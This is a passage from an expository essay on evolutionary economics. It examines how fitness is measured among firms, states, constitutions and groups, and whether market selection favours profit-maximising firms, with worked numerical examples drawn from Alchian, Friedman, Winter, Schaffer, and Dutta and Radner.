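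Fitness defined this way also depends on a firm's rivals. *Evolutionary Price Theory* (Bloch, 2025) quotes Metcalfe's view that fitness is not an intrinsic property of firms and results from how the market coordinates rival behaviours. With the same ovens and staff, a bakery growing at 5% would be the fittest in a town where its rivals were not growing and the least fit in one where they were all growing faster.

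So far the replicator equation is as much an identity as the Price equation, because it follows from the definition of a market share. It becomes a theory of competition when economists say what determines growth. Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini (2019), in *Replicator dynamics in value chains*, set out the standard version. All firms sell the same product at one price p. Firm i has unit cost cᵢ, so it earns p − cᵢ on each unit. It invests some of this profit in capacity and grows at the rate gᵢ = λ(p − cᵢ), where λ (lambda) is a constant that converts profit per unit into growth and is the same for every firm. Substituting this into the replicator equation makes the price cancel out:

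rate of change of sᵢ = sᵢλ(C − cᵢ)

C is the average unit cost, weighted by market share. Firms with below-average costs gain share, a claim that data could contradict.

Suppose the price is 10, λ is 0.05, and two firms each hold half the market, with unit costs of 7 and 9. The lower-cost firm grows by 15% a year and the other by 5%. At first, the industry grows by 10% a year and the lower-cost firm gains 2.5 percentage points of market share a year. If costs stay constant, it would take about 22 years to reach 90% of the market.

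### From low cost to growth

A firm with lower costs may not grow faster, because any step between cost and growth can fail. The low-cost firm may pay out most of its profit as dividends while its high-cost rival invests nearly everything. If λ is 0.05 for the low-cost firm and 0.2 for the high-cost one, they grow by 15% and 20%, and the high-cost firm takes over the market. Bloch's version of the model also includes the capital that a firm needs. If two firms have equal profit margins and are equally willing to invest, one that needs twice as much capital for the same volume of business grows half as fast.

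Firms also need customers for their additional output. Bloch notes that a higher price funds new capacity but attracts fewer buyers for what that capacity produces. The standard model avoids this conflict by assuming that the market clears at a single price.

Cantner and colleagues add a case in which a firm's growth depends on another firm's costs. They model chains of firms in which each supplier sells only to its own partner. In a hypothetical example, one engine maker has a unit cost of 4 and supplies a car assembler that adds 3, while a rival has a unit cost of 3 and supplies an assembler that adds 6. The cars cost 7 and 9. The cheaper car wins customers, so the engine maker with the higher cost gains market share and the average cost of engines rises. Cantner and colleagues call this a regressive development and offer it as one reason why direct tests of the replicator model on firm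 data have given mixed results.

Even in that case, the winning engine maker is the fitter firm on Metcalfe's measure, because it grew faster. But its faster growth does not show that it was more efficient. Anyone who says that market selection favours efficient firms therefore needs evidence for the steps that link efficiency to growth.

### Fisher's theorem in a market

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Under this theorem, a population's fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness (the average squared distance from the mean). *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process* (Metcalfe, 1994) develops a counterpart for competing firms.

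The market version follows from the replicator equation. If each firm's growth rate stays constant, the industry's growth rate changes only because market shares do:

rate of change of G = Σ sᵢ(gᵢ − G)gᵢ = Var(g)

A variance can't be negative, so average fitness rises as long as firms grow at different rates. In the two-firm example, growth rates of 15% and 5% have a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025, so industry growth initially rises by a quarter of a percentage point a year. By the same reasoning, average unit cost falls at the rate λVar(c), which is initially 0.05 a year. By the time the lower-cost firm has 90% of the market, the variance in cost has dropped from 1 to 0.36, and average cost falls by only 0.018 a year.

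The theorem does not guarantee progress, because growth rates seldom stay constant. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that most readers had misunderstood Fisher, who was describing only the part of the change in fitness due to natural selection. The rest comes from changes in the environment, which for Fisher included population pressure and competing species. Since these keep altering what counts as fit, Price concluded that average fitness is about as likely to fall as to rise.

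If a market's customers buy the same total quantity every year, the industry's growth rate is always zero, whatever the variance in firms' growth rates. In the model, the price must then equal the average cost of 8, so the low-cost producer grows by 5% and the high-cost one shrinks by 5%. As the low-cost producer expands, average cost falls and so does the price, which reduces both firms' growth. The fall in price exactly cancels the gain from selection. George Price attributed to Fisher the similar idea that a species' average growth has to stay near zero most of the time, or the species would die out or overrun the earth. Selection still lowers average cost in this market, but average fitness stays the same.

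Increasing returns, where a firm's unit cost falls as it grows, can also upset the result. Suppose one firm's unit cost is 9 minus four times its market share, and its rival's is 10 minus four times its own share. The first firm would have the lower cost if the two were the same size. But if it starts with 20% of the market, its unit cost is 8.2, against 6.8 for the rival with 80%, and it loses market share every year.

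Where Fisher's theorem does hold, it holds only for the chosen measure of fitness, so the same selection can raise an industry's average growth and make it more fragile. In the industry of 200 firms, selection by sales raises the lean share from 50% to 57%. If both types keep their old prospects, the average multiple by which sales grow over a decade rises from 1.40 to 1.43, as the theorem implies. But the average chance of surviving the decade, also weighted by sales, falls from 60% to 57%.

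### Confounded selection

In the models so far, firms differ in one trait, usually cost, and compete in one market. Real firms compete for customers, workers and capital, and a trait that helps in one market may come with a handicap in another. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2016), in *Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics*, call selection confounded when a trait increases growth but its average across firms falls, or the reverse.

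In one of their illustrations, low labour costs help a firm grow, and so does the ability to change its staff quickly. But changing staff means losing know-how and paying for retraining, so adaptable firms tend to have high labour costs. The following invented figures show what can happen in an industry of equally large firms.

| Type of firm | Share of sales before | Sales multiplied by | Share of sales after |
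|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptable, high labour costs | 40% | 0.9 | 36% |
| Adaptable, low labour costs | 10% | 1.3 | 13% |
| Not adaptable, high labour costs | 10% | 0.7 | 7% |
| Not adaptable, low labour costs | 40% | 1.1 | 44% |

Adaptability adds 0.2 to the multiplier both among firms with high labour costs (0.9 against 0.7) and among firms with low ones (1.3 against 1.1). Yet the adaptable firms' share of sales falls from 50% to 49%, because four fifths of them have high labour costs, which lower the multiplier by 0.4.

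The effect of a trait on relative fitness with the other measured traits held fixed is its selection gradient, written β (beta). When firms don't change their traits, Holm and colleagues split the change in the average of trait 1 into a direct and an indirect effect:

change in average of trait 1 = β₁Var(z₁) + β₂Cov(z₁, z₂)

Adaptability is trait 1 and high labour costs are trait 2. Each has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. The direct effect on adaptability is 0.2 × 0.25 = +0.05, and the indirect effect through labour costs is −0.4 × 0.15 = −0.06. They sum to −0.01, the fall of one percentage point. If the two traits were unrelated, with a quarter of the industry in each row of the table, there would be no indirect effect and the adaptable firms' share would rise to 55%.

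This is consistent with the Price equation. If the traits stay fixed, a trait whose overall covariance with growth is positive must become more common. In the example that covariance is negative, because adaptable firms shrank by 2% while the others grew by 2%. Adaptable firms grew faster only when compared with firms that had similar labour costs. An economist who regressed growth on both traits would correctly report that adaptability helps firms grow, but would be wrong to forecast from this alone that it will spread.

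A second trait can also speed selection up. If adaptable firms tended to have low labour costs, each advantage would carry the other along.

Holm and colleagues simulated 100 firms with three traits. High values of the first trait reduced growth, and high values of the other two increased it. When the traits were drawn independently, the first trait's average fell by 0.376 in a typical run, with a standard deviation of about 1. In one run where the correlation between the first and second traits was set at 0.95, the first trait's average rose by 0.079, although its gradient was still strongly negative at −0.513. The second trait's average rose by only 0.127, despite a gradient of +0.482. The second trait offset most of the selection against the first. The third trait, which happened to be slightly correlated with the first in that run, offset the rest and produced the small rise.

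That accident matters for research on firms, where many traits go unmeasured. A gradient controls only for the traits in the data, so a harmful practice may appear to help firms grow, and may also spread, because it accompanies an unrecorded strength. Holm and colleagues gave an example with the opposite result in 2014. If firms with large administrative departments also tend to have high labour costs, selection against those costs can shrink the average department below the size that is best for growth.

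## Is survival the right measure for firms and institutions?

Growth and profit are hard to apply as measures of fitness outside markets. A trade union has no market share, and a monastery that doubles its income has not necessarily served its purpose better. But a historian can usually find out whether the union or the monastery still existed in a given year, and this is the main practical argument for measuring fitness by survival.

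Survival is the outcome researchers usually measure in organisational ecology, a branch of sociology that began with Michael Hannan and John Freeman's article *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977). Hannan and Freeman argued that organisations seldom manage to change their basic structure, so the mix of organisations in a society changes mainly because some die and others start up. Hodgson and Knudsen note that in 1989 they still held that selection works on durable, deeply embedded rules. In 1983, Freeman, Hannan and Glenn Carroll compared death rates among labour unions, semiconductor manufacturers and newspapers, which have no common measure of output. In all three populations, young organisations were more likely to die than old ones.

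The same approach works for non-commercial organisations. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) applied it to intergovernmental organisations and found that more than a third of those created since 1815 have died, although theorists had generally assumed that such organisations last.

A researcher who measures survival also doesn't have to decide what counts as an offspring. A constitution has no children, but it can end.

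### When has a firm died?

In 2012, Facebook agreed to buy Instagram, a photo-sharing service less than two years old with 13 employees, for about $1 billion. Instagram's founders and investors had succeeded by any ordinary standard, but a researcher tracking the survival of independent companies would have to record the acquisition as the company's death.

When one firm buys another, the date of the acquired firm's death is also unclear. Hewlett-Packard announced in September 2001 that it would buy the computer maker Compaq, completed the purchase in May 2002, and sold computers under the Compaq name for about another decade. Compaq's death could be dated to the announcement, the completed purchase, the end of the brand, or the breakup of its last original team, though probably nobody recorded when that team broke up.

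Whether a sold firm counts as a survivor can decide which type of firm looks fitter. Suppose we follow 100 investor-backed and 100 self-funded start-ups for five years. Of the investor-backed firms, 50 are still independent, 30 have been sold at a profit, and 20 are bankrupt. Of the self-funded firms, 65 are still independent, 5 have been sold at a profit, and 30 are bankrupt.

| Treatment of sold firms | Investor-backed survival | Self-funded survival |
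|---|---|---|
| Count them as deaths | 50% | 65% |
| Leave them out | 71% | 68% |
| Count them as survivors | 80% | 70% |

Statisticians often handle sold firms by censoring, which means treating a firm as alive until the sale and as unknown afterwards. This works only if the sold firms would otherwise have faced the same risk of death as the firms that stayed independent. That is doubtful, because buyers look for firms that are unusually promising or cheap. Freeman, Carroll and Hannan instead analysed dissolution and absorption by merger as separate kinds of death, and found that the risk to young organisations differed between the two.

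Voluntary closures raise the same problem. Brian Headd's *Redefining Business Success* (2003) used a US Census Bureau survey of business owners and found that about a third of closed businesses had been successful when they closed, in their owners' opinion. Owners may overstate their success, but some had retired or found something better to do. *Reconceptualizing Entrepreneurial Exit* (Wennberg, Wiklund and colleagues, 2010) followed 1,735 new Swedish firms for eight years and sorted exits into four kinds, by whether the firm was sold or liquidated and whether it was healthy or distressed. The founders' age, education and experience were related differently to the four kinds. A study that counts them all as "death" therefore combines events with different causes.

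### Organisations that last while failing

Survival can also make an organisation look better than it is. In *Permanently Failing Organizations* (1989), the sociologists Marshall Meyer and Lynne Zucker argued that some organisations go on for years while performing badly because different people want different things from them. The owners of a steelworks want a return on their money and would close it if it kept making losses. Its workers, its suppliers and the town around it depend on its existence, and they resist closure hardest when it is doing badly. If they are strong enough to keep it open but can't make it profitable, it may run at a loss indefinitely.

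Meyer and Zucker undermine the inference from a firm's age to its efficiency, but they don't show that survival is a bad measure of fitness. A loss-making steelworks with powerful dependants is fit by this measure, and if such firms outlast others, powerful dependants will be more common among old firms than among young ones. Meyer and Zucker relied on argument and case studies, so they didn't establish how common such organisations are.

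### Removal without multiplication

Even with a clear definition of death, survival covers only half of what people usually mean when they say a successful type spreads. Deaths can raise a type's share of a population but not its numbers.

In *Underqualified*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2011) use the firms that survive an industry shakeout, a period when many competitors fail, as an example of subset selection, like the chickens that survive a fox's attack. They hold that this kind of removal can never increase complexity. Only successor selection, which involves copies or descendants, can do that.

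If no new firms replaced those removed from the industry of 200, about 33 cautious firms and one lean firm would remain after fifty years. The cautious share would have risen from 50% to 97%, while the number of cautious firms would have fallen by two thirds. To keep that number at 100, the 80 cautious firms that survive each decade would have to produce 20 more, by founding companies or attracting imitators. Aldrich and colleagues say that a theory of selection has to explain differences in fecundity as well as longevity.

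More rounds of removing firms don't help if the firms never change. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) uses the philosopher Karen Neander's image of a cylinder containing finer and finer meshes. Gravel that falls through all of them seems to have been refined in many steps, but the finest mesh alone would have let through the same stones. Likewise, if each firm can withstand recessions up to a fixed depth, five recessions leave the same firms as the worst one would have left alone.

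Subset selection also happens inside firms. Hodgson and Knudsen point out that a routine decays if staff don't use it or if people needed to perform it leave. A company can therefore survive for decades while losing most of the routines it once had, and counting surviving companies would not measure that loss.

### Fitness as persistence

Some philosophers of biology want to make persistence the general measure of fitness anyway. Their best-known example is the quaking aspen, which can reproduce by seed but also sends out underground runners. These grow into what look like separate trees but share one root system. Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, quotes Frédéric Bouchard's description of groves that live for thousands of years, the largest of which may cover more than 100 acres. A grove that spreads this way takes over ground before other species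 can, so counting only its offspring would miss most of its success.

Bouchard concluded that one lineage is fitter than another if it has a higher propensity to persist for a given amount of time. Here a lineage can be a single long-lived thing, so reproduction is one way to persist and growth is another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an earlier proposal by the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who measured fitness by the energy that an organism or community controls. His measure doesn't require offspring either, but it handles gains in efficiency poorly, which is partly why Bouchard turned to persistence.

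Bouchard's measure is a propensity, so it avoids circularity in the same way as Brandon's. But it needs a stated period, and the choice of period can reverse the ranking of two firms. Suppose one firm has a 5% chance of failing every year, and another has a 30% chance of failing in its first year and a 1% chance in each later year. The first is more likely to last five years (77% against 67%), but the second is more likely to last twenty (58% against 36%).

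Papale's main objection is that persistence alone can explain which existing traits remain common but not where new adaptations come from. A population that only loses members will probably die out before any member accumulates a series of improvements.

Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, simulated populations of up to 5,000 individuals to test what has to be added. Each had its own fixed chance of surviving each round, drawn at random between 0 and 99%.

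- When nobody reproduced, the population quickly died out.
- When one individual could produce offspring but could not pass on that ability, the population lasted longer, about 700 rounds in a typical run, and then died out too.
- When some offspring, at most a fifth, inherited the ability to reproduce, the population recovered to its full size. But the most durable type, with a 99% chance of surviving each round, levelled off at around 5% of the population, because offspring did not inherit their parents' durability.
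- When offspring did inherit it, the most durable type took over.

Bourrat still counts the first case as a weak form of natural selection. He compares it with the weathering of granite, in which feldspar turns to clay and the tougher quartz grains end up as beach sand. But the simulations show that durability spreads through a lasting population only if something passes it on. Among firms, this requires long-lived firms to start others like themselves or be imitated.

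A single firm may also change as it goes along. Arthur illustrates this with a combination lock that has 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second would need about 10²⁵ years, on average, to hit a given phrase. If each correct letter stays in place, the phrase takes about ten minutes, even if the letters have to come up in order. There is only one lock, and it has no offspring. According to Arthur, this kind of accumulation requires that a thing's features vary at random, that some of its states last longer than others, and that it doesn't lose its improvements too fast to build on them.

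A bakery that tries one change a month and keeps the ones that work can improve in the same way without any rival going bankrupt. But if firms are the bearers of fitness, all of this improvement falls under the within-firm term of the Price equation. It counts as selection only if the bearers are the bakery's recipes and habits. Arthur's argument therefore supports using persistence to measure the fitness of practices within a changing firm, but not the claim that an industry improved because its fitter firms outlived the others.

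Papale's solution is to replace parents and offspring with a population that has a memory and renews itself. For instance, new restaurant owners might copy what restaurants in a town generally do rather than copy any one restaurant. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, reject this and defend the role of parents. Both sides agree that deaths alone are not enough for selection to produce adaptations.

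### How states die

States seem well suited to a measure based on survival, since they are few and their ends are usually well known. In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors*, Hendrik Spruyt (1994) asked why the sovereign state displaced the other forms of rule that arose in late medieval Europe. He compared France with the Hanseatic League of trading towns and the Italian city-states, at a time when emperors and popes claimed authority over all Christians. Sovereign rulers could standardise coinage, weights and courts, and make treaties that bound everyone in their territory, whereas the League could not reliably hold its member towns to an agreement. Sovereign states also preferred to deal with each other, which gave outsiders a reason to copy them.

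Spruyt uses comparative history, which yields no death rate, to explain why a form of organisation died out. The Hanseatic League held its last general assembly in 1669, but its leading towns, Lübeck and Hamburg, outlived it. A researcher who counted surviving towns would have missed the change Spruyt set out to explain.

Political scientists who study individual states count a narrower event as death. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy, as does Tanisha Fazal. By this definition, Bavaria died when it joined the German Empire in 1871, although it kept its own king until 1918.

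Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, wrote that scholars often assume survival is a state's main goal but had never systematically studied how often or why states die. She argued that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are especially vulnerable. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer and gain an advantage, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone.

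This finding makes it harder to infer good institutions from long survival. If buffer states die regardless of their laws and armies, their deaths do not select for better ones. A state's location can be described in advance, so explaining survival by location isn't circular, but other states can't copy it.

The survival of states has also become less informative. Fazal reports in *State Death* that about half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, but that such deaths have been rare since 1945, which she attributes partly to changing norms about conquest. Rare deaths can't do much to change how common an institution is. If half of 200 states have some institution and four states without it die, the institution's share rises only from 50% to 51%.

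The figures depend heavily on which states the researcher lists. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011* counts 363 states over the period, 100 of them missing from the earlier list it revises. The number existing at one time fell from 134 in 1816 to a low in 1912 and has risen since 1945. Griffiths (2025) reports that such lists still include no states for much of Africa, Asia and the Middle East in the nineteenth century. Using a newer dataset that corrects for this, he and his colleagues find that there were more states in 1825 than there are today, and that a great many ceased to exist when European colonisers arrived.

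The omissions can affect conclusions about causes as well as totals. Lemke's *How States Die* counts any state-like body that controls a populated territory, whether or not it has diplomatic recognition. In this larger population, neither strength nor victory in conflict is associated with longer survival. A researcher who starts from a list of recognised states leaves out many of the contenders that failed.

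The sovereign state spread in the twentieth century because people founded new states on an existing model, and the survival rate of older states doesn't capture this. Colonial empires broke up into dozens of new countries, nearly all of which took the form of a sovereign state. The sociologist Charles Tilly's dictum that war made the state suggests that fighting should leave fewer and larger states, but Cederman, Girardin and colleagues find in *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State* that this logic does not extend to the twentieth century.

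### How long constitutions last

Constitutions end far more often than states do. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2006) compiles the constitutional history of every independent state from 1789 to 2005, a total of 736 constitutions. Their mean lifespan was 14.9 years and the median was eight. Western European constitutions lasted 32 years on average, Latin American ones 12.4, and African ones less than ten. Haiti and the Dominican Republic together produced almost a tenth of the total.

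In this study, a constitution's life ends when someone suspends or formally replaces it. Elkins and colleagues chose this definition for its clarity. They considered using the date when a constitution stopped having any practical effect, but they could not measure that for every country. Formal labels can also be misleading. South Korea has overhauled its constitution several times by amending it, whereas Cambodia may have made only small changes when it adopted a "new" one in 1989. The researchers therefore recorded the official label and also judged for themselves whether the system had really changed.

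Estimates of the typical lifespan vary. Another version of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gives a mean of 17 years. The publisher of *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), the book that came out of the project, states that only half of constitutions last more than nine years, while a University of Illinois description of the same book gives the figure as nineteen. Some variation is to be expected because researchers have to decide how to count constitutions still in force, whose final lifespans are unknown.

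Long survival does not necessarily mean success. Elkins and colleagues think that enduring constitutions generally favour stable democracy, but they accept that a constitution can outlive its usefulness and distort politics. Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation should be bound by the decisions of an earlier one. Mexico's 1917 constitution was progressive for its time, but the country was not governed in line with it until the 1940s. For its first two decades, it counted as surviving under the study's definition but had limited effect.

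Age may also be a cause of quality. Elkins and colleagues suggest that the United States constitution works partly because American political life has grown around its peculiarities. Citizens can resist a president who oversteps the limits only if they agree on what the limits are, and reaching agreement takes time. If so, a constitution that survives its early years by luck may become better suited to its country because it survived. Comparing old constitutions with young ones then wouldn't show what the old ones were like when they were new.

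### Groups and the rules they follow

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) asked whether customs that benefit a whole group could spread among small societies because groups without them die out. Using ethnographers' reports from several parts of New Guinea, they estimated that between about 2% and 31% of groups became extinct per generation. They calculated that at these rates a beneficial custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread. That is fast enough to matter for the slow growth of complex societies, but much too slow to explain a change within a few decades.

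Extinction in these reports usually means that a group ended as a political unit. After a defeat, the survivors usually scattered and took refuge with relatives or allies in other groups, and they may have carried their customs with them. If so, the group was a poor vehicle for those customs by Hodgson and Knudsen's first test for an interactor, because the customs did not perish with it. The process also requires successful groups to grow, split and occupy the land that the losers left, which makes it successor selection.

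Friedrich Hayek made the growth of groups central to his theory. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) he argued that rules such as respect for private property and contracts spread because the groups that followed them, often without understanding why, grew in population and wealth relative to others. A group could grow through births or by attracting outsiders. Suppose two groups each start with 1,000 people, and a century later one still has 1,000 while the other has 3,000. A count of extinctions ranks them equally because both survived, but Hayek would say that the second had the more successful rules.

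Hayek's measure combines population and wealth, so it can register success even where no group dies out. This suits modern societies better than counting extinctions does. But population and wealth may not grow together. If one group doubles its population with the same total wealth, and another doubles its wealth with the same population, Hayek gives no way to weigh people against wealth and decide which group's rules did better. Groups also follow many rules at once, so a harmful rule can spread as a group prospers because of its other rules, just as a costly trait can spread among firms that have some other strength.

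## Does competition favour firms that maximise profit?

Unlike a constitution or a village custom, a firm keeps accounts, and its profit seems to affect both its survival and its growth. A firm that earns more than it spends can pay its debts and open new branches, while one that keeps losing money will usually run out. Some economists have gone further and argued that competition leaves only firms that make as much profit as they can.

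### Enough profit, or the most profit?

Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) starts from the fact that nobody knows in advance what a business decision will earn. Each option has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap. If one plan has a higher average profit and another has less risk of a large loss, the owner cannot use the rule "maximise profit" to choose between them. An economist can still say something about which firms will last, because firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their owners' motives.

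He illustrated this with travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though an onlooker might think they had planned ahead. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the travellers stranded there can set off again, and traffic shifts to that road although nobody has changed course.

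Even a long run of success is weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins for eight hours a day and each pair stops when its two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may likewise have survived by luck, and we can't judge how likely that is without knowing how many firms started.

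Alchian thought that real firms copy successful rivals and experiment rather than behave at random. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection. But he thought an economist could make predictions even if firms never adapted. Suppose wages rise and every employer says he will not change the size of his workforce. Firms that use less labour relative to machinery now have lower costs than their rivals and survive more often, so the average surviving firm uses less labour. This reasoning predicts the direction of change, but it doesn't imply that any survivor has found the most profitable way to run its business.

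Tokumaru recounts in *Innovation and Organization* that other economists soon drew the stronger conclusion. Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that active competition would in the long run leave only firms that had completely or almost completely optimised their position. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms behave as if they were maximising their expected returns, because businesses that happen to behave this way prosper and expand, while others tend to lose resources. The owner need not calculate those returns, just as an expert billiard player need not solve equations before a shot.

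Suppose the best possible restaurant in a town would earn $100,000 a year. One existing restaurant earns $20,000, another earns $50,000, and a third loses $10,000. The two profitable restaurants survive on Alchian's criterion. Friedman's assumption would be wrong about both, since neither behaves as a maximiser would.

Strong competition can eliminate profitable firms whose costs are higher than their rivals'. Suppose three restaurants can make the same meal for $6, $7 and $8, and all sell it at a profit for $9. If the restaurant with the lowest cost keeps expanding, the price may fall to $6, and then only restaurants that can make the meal for $6 will avoid a loss. But $6 is only the lowest cost among the methods firms have tried. If an untried kitchen layout would reduce the cost to $5, the bankruptcy of the other restaurants won't reveal it. Alchian made this point when he wrote that success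 is selected from the actions firms actually try, "not from some set of perfect actions".

### Objections and conditions

The economist Edith Penrose, later known for her theory of how firms grow, attacked the use of biological analogies to explain firms in 1952. According to Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, her main objection was that they neglect conscious motives, above all the businessman's search for profit. She also thought that biological language gives the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness'" and draws attention away from ethics and public policy. As an example she cited John D. Rockefeller, who compared the growth of a large business to breeding a splendid rose by sacrificing the buds around it.

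The objection about motives weakens the theory only slightly, because Alchian allowed for purposeful behaviour, and a firm that chose its methods deliberately can go bankrupt as easily as one that found them by chance. The warning about naturalness concerns how people use the theory, not whether it is true. Penrose also argued, as Tokumaru reports, that firms try to change their surroundings, and this point is harder to answer. A manufacturer worried about the supply of steel may buy a steelworks, and its rivals may then have to find other suppliers. An economist who knows what a firm needs to survive today can't easily tell which firms will survive once they have all reacted to one another. Penrose became more sympathetic to evolutionary economics later in life.

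In 1964 Sidney Winter built a model to find out when selection would produce the result Friedman described. Tokumaru's account of Winter's work on the problem includes several demanding conditions:

- Firms follow lasting rules for decisions such as pricing and investment.
- Profitable firms reinvest and grow, while loss-making firms shrink.
- New entrants don't keep replenishing the less profitable types.
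- Conditions stay the same for long enough to remove the losers, and the winners' own growth doesn't change prices so much that some other rule becomes more profitable.

Even if all this holds, selection may not remove firms with inferior rules. Suppose one bakery works out the most profitable number of loaves every week and another always bakes 100. While 100 is the most profitable number, the two bakeries earn the same and can both survive indefinitely. The difference in their rules matters only when conditions change. If flour doubles in price and the most profitable number falls to 60, the second bakery may start losing money, but it will disappear only if flour stays expensive for long enough. Winter's model therefore supports a weaker claim than Friedman's, that under strict conditions the survivors take the most profitable action at current prices, though not necessarily at other prices.

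### Hurting rivals more than oneself

A firm with market power, meaning that its own output affects the price, can sometimes gain an advantage over its rivals by earning less profit than it could. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, called this behaviour spiteful because the firm lowers its own chance of survival but lowers its competitors' chances by more.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus their total output.

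| Output of firm A | Output of firm B | Price | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both firms produce 4, neither can raise its profit by changing its output alone. If A produces 6 anyway, the price falls from 4 to 2. A's profit drops by 4, because its extra sales make up for part of the lower price, while B's drops by 8, which leaves A earning more than B.

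Suppose each firm faces a bill at the end of the year, equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 20, and closes if its profit doesn't cover it. When both firms produce 4, each has an 80% chance of surviving. When A produces 6 and B still produces 4, A's chance falls to 60% and B's to 40%. Among 100 such pairs, we would expect 60 spiteful firms and 40 profit maximisers to survive. If no firm had been spiteful, we would expect 160 to survive.

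But spite does not always spread. Suppose there are many separate towns, each with two competing firms paired at random, and half of all firms are spiteful. A profit maximiser has an 80% chance of survival if its rival is also a maximiser and a 40% chance if its rival is spiteful, an average of 60%. A spiteful firm has a 60% chance against a maximiser and no chance against another spiteful firm, because the price falls to zero, so its average is 30%. A spiteful firm is therefore more likely to survive than a maximiser in the same town, but less likely to survive than the average maximiser across all towns. Given these chances for each pairing, spiteful firms would have the lower average whatever their share of all firms.

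Survival therefore depends on relative profit when direct rivals compete for a limited number of places, as when a bank may renew only one of two loans or the richer firm may buy the poorer one. It depends on absolute profit when each firm has to cover its own fixed cost. If the bill in the example were fixed at 5, both firms would survive whatever A did, and spite would only cost A 4. If it were fixed at 14, A's spite would destroy both firms. A bill of 10 would make aggression profitable, because B would close and A could then earn 36 a year as a monopolist without changing its output. But a firm that chose aggression for this reason would be pursuing long-run profit, so it would not be spiteful in Schaffer's sense.

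Alchian used both an absolute and a relative standard without separating them. He made positive profit the test of survival, but he also compared business to a race in which the prize goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf". The two standards give the same result when competition pushes every firm except the best into loss, but different results when several firms can make a profit at once or when none can.

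### Why paying out the most can be fatal

Maximising profit can also make a firm less likely to survive when it has no rivals to harm. Tokumaru describes a 1986 simulation by Ulrich Witt in which profit-maximising firms earned the most but were less likely to last than firms that adapted by simple rules. The maximisers operated so close to the ideal size that they had little margin for error when demand changed unexpectedly.

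Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, proved a stronger result. They distinguish a firm's earnings from the money it pays out to its owners. A firm that maximised only its expected earnings over time would never pay anything out, since each payment brings bankruptcy closer, and its owners would never see a return. They therefore define profit as the expected value of all future payouts, discounted at the interest rate.

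In the model, a firm starts with some capital. Random earnings raise or lower it, payouts to owners reduce it, and the firm closes if it reaches zero. Money kept in the firm protects it against a run of losses, but each extra dollar kept is worth less than the one before. At some level of capital, an extra dollar is worth no more inside the firm than paid out to its owners. A firm that maximises profit pays out nothing while its capital is below this level and pays out any excess above it. Its capital therefore never exceeds this level, and given enough time, a run of losses large enough to wipe it out will occur with probability 1.

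Suppose a firm starts with capital of 50, its yearly earnings average 10 with a standard deviation of 20, and the interest rate is 5%. Dutta and Radner's formulas then give a ceiling of about 84 and an average life of about 116 years. If the standard deviation is 30, the ceiling rises to about 120, but the average life falls to 38 years.

A firm that pays out a steady amount each year can do better. If average earnings are m, the yearly payout is w, the starting capital is y and the yearly variance of earnings is s, then whenever m is greater than w

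chance of never failing = 1 − exp[−2(m − w)y/s]

With the original figures and a payout of 6, this is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. The firm keeps 4 a year on average, so if it survives its early years, it will probably have built up more capital than any plausible run of losses could destroy. If it paid out 10 or more, it would certainly fail eventually.

The steady firm costs its owners money. At the start, its expected payouts are worth about 91 and the maximiser's are worth about 164. But both figures exceed the 50 that investors put in, so investors would fund both firms unless they could get a better return elsewhere. The result rests on several assumptions:

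- Every course of action is risky, so a firm can't retreat to a safe income.
- Each extra dollar of capital adds less to a firm's expected yearly earnings than it would earn in interest.
- A firm that runs out of capital closes. Rescues could keep it going, but Dutta and Radner argue that if each one costs more than the last, the owners will eventually give up.
- Firms differ in how productive they can be, and others can't copy the best technology instantly. If investors could find an unlimited supply of equally productive firms run by maximisers, they would have no reason to fund anyone else.

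Friedman's claim fails even if new firms keep entering. Suppose one maximiser and one steady firm with the original figures enter every year. The number of maximisers eventually levels off at about 116, because each lasts 116 years on average, while steady firms that will never fail accumulate at a rate of 63 a century. After 1,000 years, maximisers would make up about 15% of the firms, and their share would keep falling towards zero. Most industries don't stay recognisable for that long, so the theorem is a better guide to the logic of selection than to what an economist would see in thirty years of data.

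Takeovers are a more practical difficulty, because the steady firm tends to accumulate capital without limit, and someone could buy it, take out the surplus and run it as a maximiser. Dutta and Radner accept that this threat might restrain hoarding, depending on how much takeovers cost. They also note that Nelson and Winter use "profit" to mean earnings, and that selection would favour profit maximisers in a fully rational version of Nelson and Winter's model. The disagreement is therefore partly about what a firm is supposed to maximise.

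### Which investors end up with the wealth?

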